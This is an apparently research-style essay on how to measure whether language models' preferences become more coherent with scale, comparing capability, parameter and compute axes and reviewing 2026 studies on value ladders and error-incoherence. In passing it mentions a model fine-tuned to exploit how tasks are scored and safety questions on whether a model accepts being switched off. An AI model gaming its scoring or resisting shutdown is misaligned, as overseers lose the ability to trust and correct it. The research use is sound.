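Campbell and Fiske also required two measures of the same trait to agree. If coherence measured from word answers hardly correlated with coherence measured from letter answers, a weaker trend between formats might mean only that the two coherence measures capture different things. *Utility Engineering* provides data on 23 models for the top-left cell. Filling the other three cells would require giving the same models a second knowledge test and a second preference test.

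### Changing the capability axis

The easiest change is to measure capability with a test that doesn't use answer letters. GSM8K answers are numbers and NQ-Open answers are short facts, but both tests measure different abilities from MMLU, so a weaker trend could have several causes. A better comparison keeps MMLU's questions and has each model write out its answer. The cloze version of MMLU does something similar for open models, and it nearly removed the advantage of newer models at equal compute. That result concerns practice with the format, but it shows that the letters alone can shift the scores of groups of models by several points.

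Switching to a harder multiple-choice test doesn't help. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so a random guess is right only 10% of the time. For a model that would otherwise score 80%, each percentage point of random answers lowers the score by 0.7 points, compared with 0.55 on MMLU. GPQA Diamond also has lettered options. Averaging many lettered tests leaves the same weakness, because it removes only the quirks of individual tests.

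### Controlling for answer consistency

Researchers could also measure answer consistency separately and adjust for it. The questions should be ones that every model in the sample can answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, with lettered options in both orders. The share of answers that change when the options swap places gives a score z. The partial correlation between MMLU accuracy (x) and coherence (y) then estimates how closely they would be related among models with the same z:

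$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

With the score reversed, a higher z means steadier answers. If z has a correlation of 0.7 with both MMLU accuracy and utility model fit, controlling for z reduces the correlation between accuracy and fit from 0.756 to 0.52. If both correlations with z are 0.8, it falls to 0.32.

The questions used to calculate z must come from outside both tests. If z were calculated from the preference answers, adjusting for it would remove part of the coherence the study is meant to measure. Adjusting for an unreliable z would leave some of the artefact in place. The adjustment can also remove too much. If greater capability makes models read questions more carefully, steadier answers are a real effect of capability, and someone who counts every inconsistency as incoherence would want to keep that part of the trend. Removing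 strongly position-biased models from the sample, as one 2026 analysis does, is a cruder method with the same drawback, and it also narrows the range of capability at the low end.

### Measuring coherence without letters

The remaining option is to change the preference test. New labels, such as Red and Blue, would be a partial fix, but Mazeika and colleagues tried them only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the artefact should be largest in weak models. Changing the labels also wouldn't remove a preference for whichever option comes first.

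Their utility-maximisation test comes closer, because models answer open questions in their own words. Its results correlate with MMLU accuracy as strongly as average confidence does, which suggests that the coherence trend isn't only due to how consistently models choose letters. But the researchers compare each open answer with scores fitted to lettered choices, so a model that chooses letters inconsistently will seem to maximise utility less often, even if its open answers are perfectly consistent.

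Graham and colleagues avoid letters altogether. They wrote 175 short, clear questions, either with high stakes or with an obviously desirable answer, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain a contradiction. Each model answers every question 20 times in its own words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorts the 20 answers into groups, or positions, that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, the spread is

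$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The exponential of H gives an effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible, 2 if they split evenly into two groups and about 1.2 if one answer contradicts the other 19. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models average about 1.06. All 20 answers are compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The judge's groupings held up when Graham and colleagues shuffled the answers, used a smaller judge and tested made-up answer sets with known groups.

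The same researchers tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, and found that they contradicted themselves far more than the original. When asked who it was, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Most of the fine-tuned models did as well on GSM8K as before, so this kind of coherence can fall without any measured loss of mathematical ability.

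The model trained on insecure code lost 16 points on GSM8K, and the model trained to exploit how tasks are scored lost 20. These were also the two least coherent models. Neither GSM8K nor the coherence questions use lettered answers, so removing that shared format doesn't remove every cause the two scores share. Training that damages a model in general can lower both.

The method would need changes before it could test a coherence trend. It detects contradictions between answers to one question, but doesn't check whether choices among many outcomes fit one ranking. Graham and colleagues also designed it to flag only glaring cases, so frontier models all score near the best possible result. A test closer to *Utility Engineering* would keep the 500 outcomes, have each model write out which of two it prefers, and swap the order in which the question mentions the two. Running that version on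 the original 23 models, with MMLU answered in words, would fill the three missing cells of Campbell and Fiske's table.

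## Parameter count and training compute as axes

Parameter count and training compute avoid the overlap between MMLU and the preference test because neither is measured by asking the model questions. A tendency to pick the first option can lower both a model's MMLU score and the fit of its utility model, but it can't change the model's parameter count. Training on multiple-choice questions also barely changes either measure.

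The coherence measure still relies on answer letters. If larger models are better at handling them, their choices will look more coherent on a plot against size even if their values are no more orderly. Plotting against parameter count or training compute prevents a particular model's quirks from affecting both axes, but it doesn't remove the effect of a skill that grows with size.

### Estimating training compute

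Researchers usually estimate training compute from the parameter count and the amount of training text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use the standard formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, a typical parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

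*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives the same compute figure from those parameter and token counts.

The table applies the formula to three models from Mazeika and colleagues' list. The Llama 2 figures come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), and the Qwen figures come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The MMLU scores are for base models given five worked examples. The score in the Llama 3.1 row is for Llama 3 8B, which Meta released three months earlier.

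| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | MMLU, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 74.2% |

Llama 2 70B has about nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and ten times as many as Qwen2.5 7B. But the three models' training compute differs by less than 20%, and Qwen2.5 7B scores more than 5 points higher on MMLU than either of the others. Parameter count, training compute and MMLU score each rank the three models differently.

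The order by compute is the least certain. Meta's later report gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, which would lower the estimate to 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as for Qwen2.5 7B. The estimate for Qwen2.5 7B falls to 7.0 × 10²³ if we use the Qwen team's count of 6.5 billion parameters, which excludes the tables for converting tokens into numbers. On an axis that covers several powers of ten, the three models are effectively tied.

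Preference researchers test chat models. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 69.4% on MMLU with five worked examples. The Qwen team reports chat-model results on MMLU-Redux, a rechecked selection of MMLU questions, where Qwen2.5 7B scores 75.4% and Llama 3.1 8B scores 67.2%. The gap between these two models is about 8 points both before and after chat training.

Mazeika and colleagues' main plots probably omit Llama 2 70B but include Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the pair that helps separate size from MMLU accuracy. The base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 60.9% on MMLU, against 54.8% for Llama 2 13B. If the Qwen team trained every size on all 18 trillion tokens, the two models' training compute is nearly equal, at 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 13B and 1.62 × 10²³ for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The pair can then also test compute as a third explanation, because the two models should be about equally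 coherent if coherence depends on compute.

Across 13 base models (three from Llama 2, three from Llama 3 and seven from Qwen2.5), the developers' figures give a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between MMLU score and estimated training compute, but only 0.80 between MMLU score and parameter count. If the 0.97 correlation also held for Mazeika and colleagues' models, their correlation of 0.756 between MMLU accuracy and utility model fit would imply a correlation of about 0.57 to 0.89 between compute and fit. Replacing MMLU with compute is therefore unlikely to remove the trend in a sample like theirs, though using parameter count could weaken it much more.

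### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has two parameter counts, total and active. Qwen2-57B-A14B, for example, has 57 billion parameters in total, of which about 14 billion are active for any one token.

The compute formula requires the number of parameters active for each token, because the others are not used to process that token. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute of Qwen2-57B-A14B fourfold.

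For a parameter axis, the choice is less clear, because experts that are inactive for one token can still hold knowledge used for another. The Qwen2 series offers a rough test. On MMLU-Redux, the chat version of the 7B model scores 67.3%, the 57B mixture-of-experts model 72.6% and the 72B model 81.6%. A straight line between the two ordinary models, with size on a logarithmic scale, suggests that an ordinary model would need about 17 billion parameters to score 72.6%, which is close to the mixture-of-experts model's active count and far from its total. But this is only one mixture-of-experts model, and the amount of training text may have differed between the three.

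A study that includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models should state whether it plots total or active parameters. Qwen2-57B-A14B has 57 billion total parameters and 14 billion active ones, so the choice shifts its point by 0.6 on a log10 axis, more than a quarter of the distance between the smallest and largest open Qwen2.5 models.

### Data quality and distillation

Training compute measures how much arithmetic was done in training, regardless of what text the model was trained on. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B used nearly equal compute, but the Qwen model leads by 7.6 points on MMLU and by 30 points on the maths test GSM8K (85.4% against 55.3%). The Qwen team used earlier chat models to filter the training text, added specialised maths and code data, and cut back on repetitive text from shopping and social media sites. Part of the lead may come from test preparation, which also raises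 scores at equal compute.

Even a small amount of data can have a large effect. Meta found that ending the training of Llama 3 8B with examples from the GSM8K training set improved its performance on held-out GSM8K questions by 24%, while the 405B model hardly improved. Meta says it excluded the training sets of common benchmarks from the data it actually used for this phase.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The Qwen team generated some of the training text for Qwen2.5 with two 72-billion-parameter models, and Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models after their main training. Neither developer's parameter or token counts reflect this help.

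Epoch AI's article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's compute should include the compute of the larger model that generated its data. Neither option works well for a capability axis. Adding the compute of Llama 3.1 405B to that of Llama 3.1 8B would increase the smaller model's total more than fiftyfold and put the two models at almost the same position. Leaving it out ignores what the larger model contributed to the smaller one's training.

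Distillation could also flatten a coherence trend. A small model trained on a large model's answers may pick up some of the large model's consistency, and so choose more coherently than other models its size. A weak trend with size among distilled models would then be weak evidence of how coherence changes with size when models are trained without distillation.

### Post-training and reasoning at answer time

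The usual estimate of training compute covers only pretraining. Post-training adds little to the total in a model such as Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen team fine-tuned the model with two passes over about a million example answers. Even if every example had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the two passes would add less than 0.4% to the 18 trillion tokens of pretraining. The reinforcement learning that followed added some more compute.

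Post-training can change a model's choices without changing its size. Mazeika and colleagues' list of models includes both Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have the same position on a parameter axis, so size can't explain any difference in coherence between them.

Post-training has also become a larger share of training compute. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark. An axis based only on pretraining compute would place two equally capable models about a factor of ten apart if only one of them had this reasoning training.

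A reasoning model can also write out many steps before it answers, which takes far more computation than giving a letter immediately but doesn't count as training compute. The same model can therefore have different scores, and perhaps different coherence, at the same training compute. Researchers who let only some models reason first would be changing the test as well as the model.

### Models without published figures

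Meta and Alibaba published parameter and token counts for their main open models. Alibaba did not publish these counts for Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, two mixture-of-experts models that it offers only as online services. Researchers need outside estimates for these two models and for the five proprietary models in the *Utility Engineering* sample.

One method estimates training compute from processor hours. Touvron and colleagues report that training Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 processors. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations per second, so that many hours at full speed would be 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs commonly reach 30% to 50% of full speed, which gives 5.8 to 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND estimate of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP is inside this range. For a proprietary model, the analyst usually has to guess the processor hours too.

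Prices are weaker evidence of a model's size, because they also depend on profit margins, demand and how efficiently the company runs the model. The web page *GPT 4.5* notes that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output, and says this probably reflects the model's size. Analysts can also infer compute from benchmark scores, but the compute axis then depends on test answers again.

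Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 does better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI has not published the compute figures. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because the new methods gave better returns and competition left little time. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

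GPT-5 would be to the left of GPT-4.5 on a compute axis but to the right on many benchmark axes. If GPT-5 were more coherent, the pair would support a trend with benchmark scores and weaken a trend with compute.

The result also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, but with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Experiments are a large part of the total. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went neither to training runs nor to serving users.

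Errors in compute estimates matter most among leading models. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Suppose a group of models is spread evenly over a threefold range on a logarithmic scale, and outside estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. The reliability of the compute axis is 0.17, and a true correlation of 0.80 with coherence would appear as 0.33. With the same errors but a thousandfold range, the reliability is 0.89 and the correlation appears as 0.76.

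Leaving out models without published figures avoids these errors, but it changes the sample as well as the axis. If dropping the proprietary models reduced the spread of MMLU accuracy in Mazeika and colleagues' sample by 15%, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and utility model fit would fall from 0.756 to about 0.70. A researcher who drops models should recalculate the MMLU trend on the remaining ones before comparing it with a trend on size or compute.

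### Trends within and between model families

A model family is a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes. If every model in the family is trained on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to parameter count. On logarithmic scales, the two measures then differ only by a constant, so coherence has the same correlation with both. Such a family can't show whether size or compute is the better predictor of coherence.

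Ruan and colleagues describe the relation between compute and capability separately for each family:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

S_m is the capability of model m, calculated from several benchmarks, and C_m is its training compute. Each model family f has its own slope θ_f and starting level ν_f. Ruan and colleagues find that, for families with a consistent training method, a straight line accounts for more than 90% of the variance in their main capability score. This is weak evidence for any single family of three models, because a line fits three random points that well about one time in five, but they find the same pattern in many families.

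The lines for different families start at different levels, so the same amount of compute may produce a weak model in one family and a strong one in another. Release date is a major reason for this difference. According to Epoch AI's 2025 list, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the overall frontier by a year or less, so in a sample that covers two or three years, a small recent model can outperform a large old one. If newer training methods also make choices more coherent, mixing old and new models can hide a real trend with size.

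The following table shows invented data for two model families. The developer of the newer family trains smaller models on nine times as much text and uses methods that make their choices more coherent.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Utility model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 9 billion | 2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 70% |
| Older | 27 billion | 2 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 74% |
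| Older | 81 billion | 2 trillion | 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 78% |
| Newer | 1 billion | 18 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 80% |
| Newer | 3 billion | 18 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 84% |
| Newer | 9 billion | 18 trillion | 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 88% |

Within each family, fit rises by 4 points each time the parameter count triples, so it correlates perfectly with the logarithm of parameter count. But pooling the families gives a correlation of −0.30, because the newer models are smaller and more coherent. If the newer family's lead were 5 points instead of 10, the pooled correlation would be 0.03, and size would seem unrelated to fit.

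The pooled correlation is 0.55 when compute is on the axis. The two families cover the same range of compute, so the newer family's lead no longer reverses the trend, but it still adds scatter.

Family membership also affects how much evidence a sample contains, because whatever makes one model unusually coherent probably affects its siblings too. The 28 open models on Mazeika and colleagues' list belong to only six families. A standard approximation for the extra uncertainty this causes in a trend line is

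$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e$$

Here m is the typical number of models in a family, ρ_x is the share of variation in the capability axis that lies between families, and ρ_e is the same share for the residuals from the trend line. Dividing the number of models by the result gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative.

For the 28 open models, the average family size m, weighted toward larger families, is about 5.6. Parameter count varies widely within most families, so its ρ_x might be 0.2. If half the unexplained variation in coherence lies between families, the 28 models would then carry as much information as about 19 independent ones. Under the same assumption, for a quantity that is the same for a whole family, such as the number of training tokens, ρ_x is 1 and the 28 models would be equivalent to only 8 or 9 independent ones.

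The approximation assumes that the slope is the same in every family. If coherence rises steeply with size in Qwen2.5 but hardly at all in Gemma 2, the main uncertainty is how the next family will behave. The 28 models provide only six slopes for estimating that.

Researchers can remove differences in starting level by giving each family its own intercept, so that each model is compared only with others in its family. In the invented example, this recovers the perfect trend. But it also removes any effect of better training methods, which someone comparing models from different developers may want to keep. The six slopes would also not be equally reliable, because the one for OLMo 2 would depend on just two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

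## Two 2026 studies that order models by size

Mazeika and colleagues wrote that coherence "emerges with scale" but plotted it against MMLU accuracy rather than model size. Two studies from 2026 compare models by size, and both conclude that larger models are not reliably more coherent. One is about preferences, and the other is about errors on tasks but belongs to the same debate. Both conclusions depend at least as much on how the researchers measure coherence as on their use of size.

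### Value ladders

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model values an outcome more as the outcome gets better. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and built a "value ladder" around each one, with three worse versions below the original and three better versions above it. Their lab, MINT, gives an example in its slides *Incoherent Values?*. The original outcome, at step 4, is that a human is happy for ten minutes. At step 1 the human feels only a faint flicker of contentment, and at step 7 they feel more intense happiness than ever before. The researchers left out sums of money and other outcomes that differ only in quantity.

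Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the steps, and human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders using three checks. For the first two, GPT-5.5 had to pick the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven shuffled steps in exactly the intended order. The third was whether each step changed only the intended property. On this check, 9 ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 had inconclusive results, and the researchers rejected only the ladders that failed. As a result, some of the 100 ladders that survived all three checks may still change more than one property at a time.

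Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other parts of the list. It answered each pair 20 times, ten in each order, which gave 420,000 answers per model. The seven win rates for one ladder and one fixed statement form a curve, so each model has 3,000 curves.

### Strict monotonicity

Ajayi and colleagues call a curve strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. A model's score is the share of its curves that pass this test. The table shows five invented curves for the happiness ladder against the fixed statement that one alligator is saved from death.

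| Pattern | Win rates at steps 1 to 7 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90 | yes |
| Dip below one half | 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.75, 0.90 | no |
| Dip across one half | 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.55, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | no |
| Alligator always wins | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| Model always answers "A" | 0.50 at every step | yes |

If the model prefers step 5 to step 4 in a direct comparison, the dip across one half implies a circular preference: step 5 beats step 4, step 4 beats the alligator, and the alligator beats step 5. The dip below one half doesn't imply one, because the alligator beats both steps. Strict monotonicity is therefore a much stricter test than cycle probability, and a low monotonicity score doesn't contradict the cycle probability of about 2.5% that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

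The real curves contain such dips. According to MINT, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 chose the happiness over the alligator less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

A curve fails if it dips even once, so the score makes dips seem more common than they are. If each of the six moves up the ladder avoided a dip independently with probability s, a curve would pass with probability s⁶. The average score of 59.5% would then mean that about 92% of moves avoided a dip.

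Chance can also cause dips. If a model's true win rate is 0.45 at one step and 0.50 at the next, and each step has 20 independent answers, the second step will still show a lower win rate about 32% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduce this noise by setting the temperature to 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. But then ten repeats in one order add little to the first answer, and most win rates should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also describe a resampling check for separating chance dips from real ones, but their results tables don't include it.

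### The scores

Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. The table shows all of them except a base model. A curve counts as rising if the Jonckheere–Terpstra test shows a statistically significant upward trend in the model's answers, so a rising curve can still contain a dip.

| Model | Strictly monotone, no reasoning | Strictly monotone, reasoning | Rising, no reasoning | Rising, reasoning |
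|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not tested | 81.5% | not tested |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not tested | 83.6% | not tested |
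| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% | not tested | 84.0% |

The base version of GLM-4.5 has the lowest score, 10.1%, but its score is probably not comparable with the others. The researchers scored that model by the probabilities it assigned to the two letters instead of by counting written answers. These probabilities are rarely exactly tied, so a curve can fail because of tiny dips that a count of 20 answers would hide. The gap between the base and chat versions is therefore weak evidence for MINT's suggestion that post-training makes a model more coherent.

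Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not appear to emerge from a model's capability and is not primarily a function of its parameter count. MINT is more cautious on its slides, writing that "model size alone doesn't seem determinative."

### Does the score follow size?

The case against a size trend rests mainly on GPT-5.4. Its score rises from Nano to Mini and falls from Mini to Standard, with and without reasoning. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the size order comes from their names. The fall from Mini to Standard is 12.8 points without reasoning and 15.7 with it, which is probably not noise. If scores across the 100 ladders have a standard deviation of 25 points, each model's average has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

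Three models are too few to establish or rule out a trend. The Spearman correlation between size and score is 0.5 in both modes, and three models in random order would give a correlation at least that high half the time. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made Mini more coherent than Standard, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The results differ for the open models. The next table shows the four open chat models that the researchers tested without reasoning. The researchers don't state a size for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion total parameters. The last column is the share of direct comparisons between two steps of the same ladder in which the model picked the better step.

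| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Strictly monotone | Direct comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 3 billion | 58.2% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 60.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 71.9% | 97.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 79.5% | 98.6% |

The score rises with size at every step, whether we count total or active parameters, and its Pearson correlation with the logarithm of total parameters is 0.99. Four models in random order would fall in this order one time in 24. But the models come from four developers, so differences in training could explain the order just as well as size. The gap between Ministral and Llama is also small enough to be noise. When Nemotron and GLM-4.5 reason before answering, their order reverses, with Nemotron at 74.0% and GLM-4.5 at 70.7%.

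Accuracy on direct comparisons follows size more consistently. It rises with size among the four open models and from Nano to Mini to Standard in GPT-5.4 (95.8%, 98.4% and 99.0% without reasoning; 98.5%, 99.2% and 99.4% with it). Whether the study shows a size trend therefore depends partly on which of its measures one plots. But direct accuracy is an imperfect measure of coherence because it compares a model's choices with an order that Opus 4.6 wrote and GPT-5.5 checked. A model that misreads the statements will score worse even if its preferences are consistent.

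The claim about capability is harder to assess, because Ajayi and colleagues don't plot their score against any capability measure. Their best evidence is that Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B match GPT-5.4 Standard when it uses reasoning and easily beat it when it doesn't. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than either, so it is an exception to any simple trend. But Opus 4.6 is also far more capable than the two small models, and it scores 16 to 22 points higher. Benchmark scores for all ten models would show whether GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 is more typical.

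### Flat curves and Claude Opus 4.6

The high scores of Opus 4.6 should also be interpreted cautiously, because a flat curve passes the test. A flat curve can reflect a coherent preference, such as always choosing to save the alligator however intense the ten minutes of happiness, but it can also occur because the model ignores the differences between the steps. A model that always answered "A" would pass on every curve, although its performance on direct comparisons would reveal the problem.

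Ajayi and colleagues note that the average curves for Opus 4.6 are notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves pass but only 58.0% rise significantly, so at least 22.1% pass without a significant rise. The corresponding minimum for GLM-4.5 without reasoning is 0.4%.

The researchers' prediction test also suggests flatness. They fit a formula that predicts a model's choices from the step and the fixed statement, then shuffle the step numbers and refit it, so that it can use only the fixed statement. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the shuffled version's accuracy is 0.757 for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 0.526 for Nemotron without reasoning. This suggests that the fixed statement alone often determines Opus's choice.

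Across all 16 configurations, the correlation between the share of monotone curves and the share of rising curves is −0.54. The models that pass most often tend to be those whose answers change least along the ladder. Opus 4.6 may still be coherent, but its test was easier than the other models' tests. It would be fairer to choose the fixed statements separately for each model, so that each ladder's original outcome won about half the time and the curve could rise or fall.

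### Reasoning as a rival to size

Turning on reasoning raises GPT-5.4 Nano's score by 32.9 points, while the largest difference between GPT-5.4 sizes in the same mode is 28.8 points. Nano with reasoning also scores higher than Standard without it, 58.2% to 41.3%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than scale. Nano has the same position on a parameter axis in both modes, so in a sample that mixes them, reasoning can easily change coherence more than size does.

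Reasoning has a small and inconsistent effect outside the GPT-5.4 family. It raises the score by 4.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron, and lowers it by 8.8 for GLM-4.5. These three changes average slightly below zero, so the overall benefit comes entirely from GPT-5.4.

Part of the benefit may also come from flatter curves. The share of rising curves falls by 3 to 15 points with reasoning in all six models tested with and without it. In GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reasoning raises the share of monotone curves by 20.2 points and lowers the share of rising ones by 12.3. A model that reasons first may choose the same side of a comparison at every step.

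The output limit for GPT-5.4 adds further doubt. The researchers limited its output to 150 or 200 tokens when it reasoned, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. If the limit covered the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, longer attempts would have ended without an answer, and the researchers dropped replies they couldn't read. The GPT-5.4 scores with reasoning might then mainly reflect the questions it answered after brief reasoning.

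Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that reasoning helps least on subjects where models are least coherent. For GPT-5.4 Standard, reasoning raises the score from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, just one of the 100 ladders is about religion, and it produces 30 curves per model, so the rise from 7% to 10% is a single extra curve.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach coherence through mistakes. A system that fails may make the same mistake every time, as if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or it may fail in a different way each time. The researchers measure the balance between the two by splitting a model's error on each question into two parts:

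$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around the typical one. Error-incoherence is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if all of it comes from variance.

This study concerns errors on tasks, not preferences. Bias is defined only relative to a correct answer, which preference questions don't have. A model could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and still have high error-incoherence on exam questions. The researchers come closest to studying preferences with a set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being switched off, where they treat the answer labelled safe as correct.

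The other tasks are MMLU, GPQA (a science test) and SWE-bench (in which models fix real software problems). Hägele and colleagues collect at least 30 answers per question. They test three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and compare models of different sizes within three open families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3).

To study the effect of size, they sort the questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasons about them. Questions that get longer reasoning are usually harder. On easy MMLU questions, error-incoherence falls as Qwen3 models get larger. On the hardest group it tends to rise, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 shows the same pattern, while Llama 3 shows no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

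They also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both bias and variance fell as these models grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

### How the ratio can rise while answers become steadier

On exam questions, too, a larger model may give steadier answers than a smaller one and still score higher on error-incoherence, because it makes fewer systematic mistakes and so has a smaller total error.

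Suppose two models answer each of 100 questions many times. On questions a model usually gets right, it gives the correct answer 80% of the time. On the others, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time. The two models differ only in how many questions they usually get right.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it usually gets right | 40 | 80 |
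| Answers that differ from its usual one (variance) | 26% | 22% |
| Wrong answers (error) | 62% | 34% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The larger model departs from its usual answer less often, so it is steadier in the ordinary sense. But total error falls much more than variance does, so the ratio of variance to total error rises by half.

The table uses approximations that Graham and colleagues derive in an appendix. They apply to tests in which each answer is a single letter. If a share p_m of the answers is the model's most common one and a share p_g is correct, then for one question

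$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

When a model's most common answer is correct, the correct answer's share equals the most common answer's share, so their ratio is about 1 no matter how often the model errs. If two models each give their most common answer eight times out of nine, the one whose most common answer is correct scores 1.000, while the one whose most common answer is wrong scores 0.125 if its remaining answer is correct.

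Hägele and colleagues also report results using the Brier score, which measures error with squared differences. The problem remains, with a ratio of about 0.89 for the model that is usually right and 0.11 for the one that is usually wrong.

The ratio answers the researchers' original question, which is whether a model's failures will be systematic. They state that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. But the ratio is misleading as a measure of how coherent the model is in general.

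### The reanalysis

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original answers with four other measures: the entropy of the answers, the chance that two answers to the same question differ, the flip rate (how often an answer differs from the model's most common one) and the lapse rate (how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right). Only the lapse rate uses the answer key.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures are lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. So the larger models are more consistent, even on the questions where error-incoherence rises with size in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Graham and colleagues find the same on both the whole of GPQA and its hardest fifth.

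The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models vary their answers less, and in some families variation accounts for a larger share of their remaining errors. Only the first finding resembles what preference researchers mean by coherence. It agrees with the trend Mazeika and colleagues report, but it comes from exam questions and three model families.

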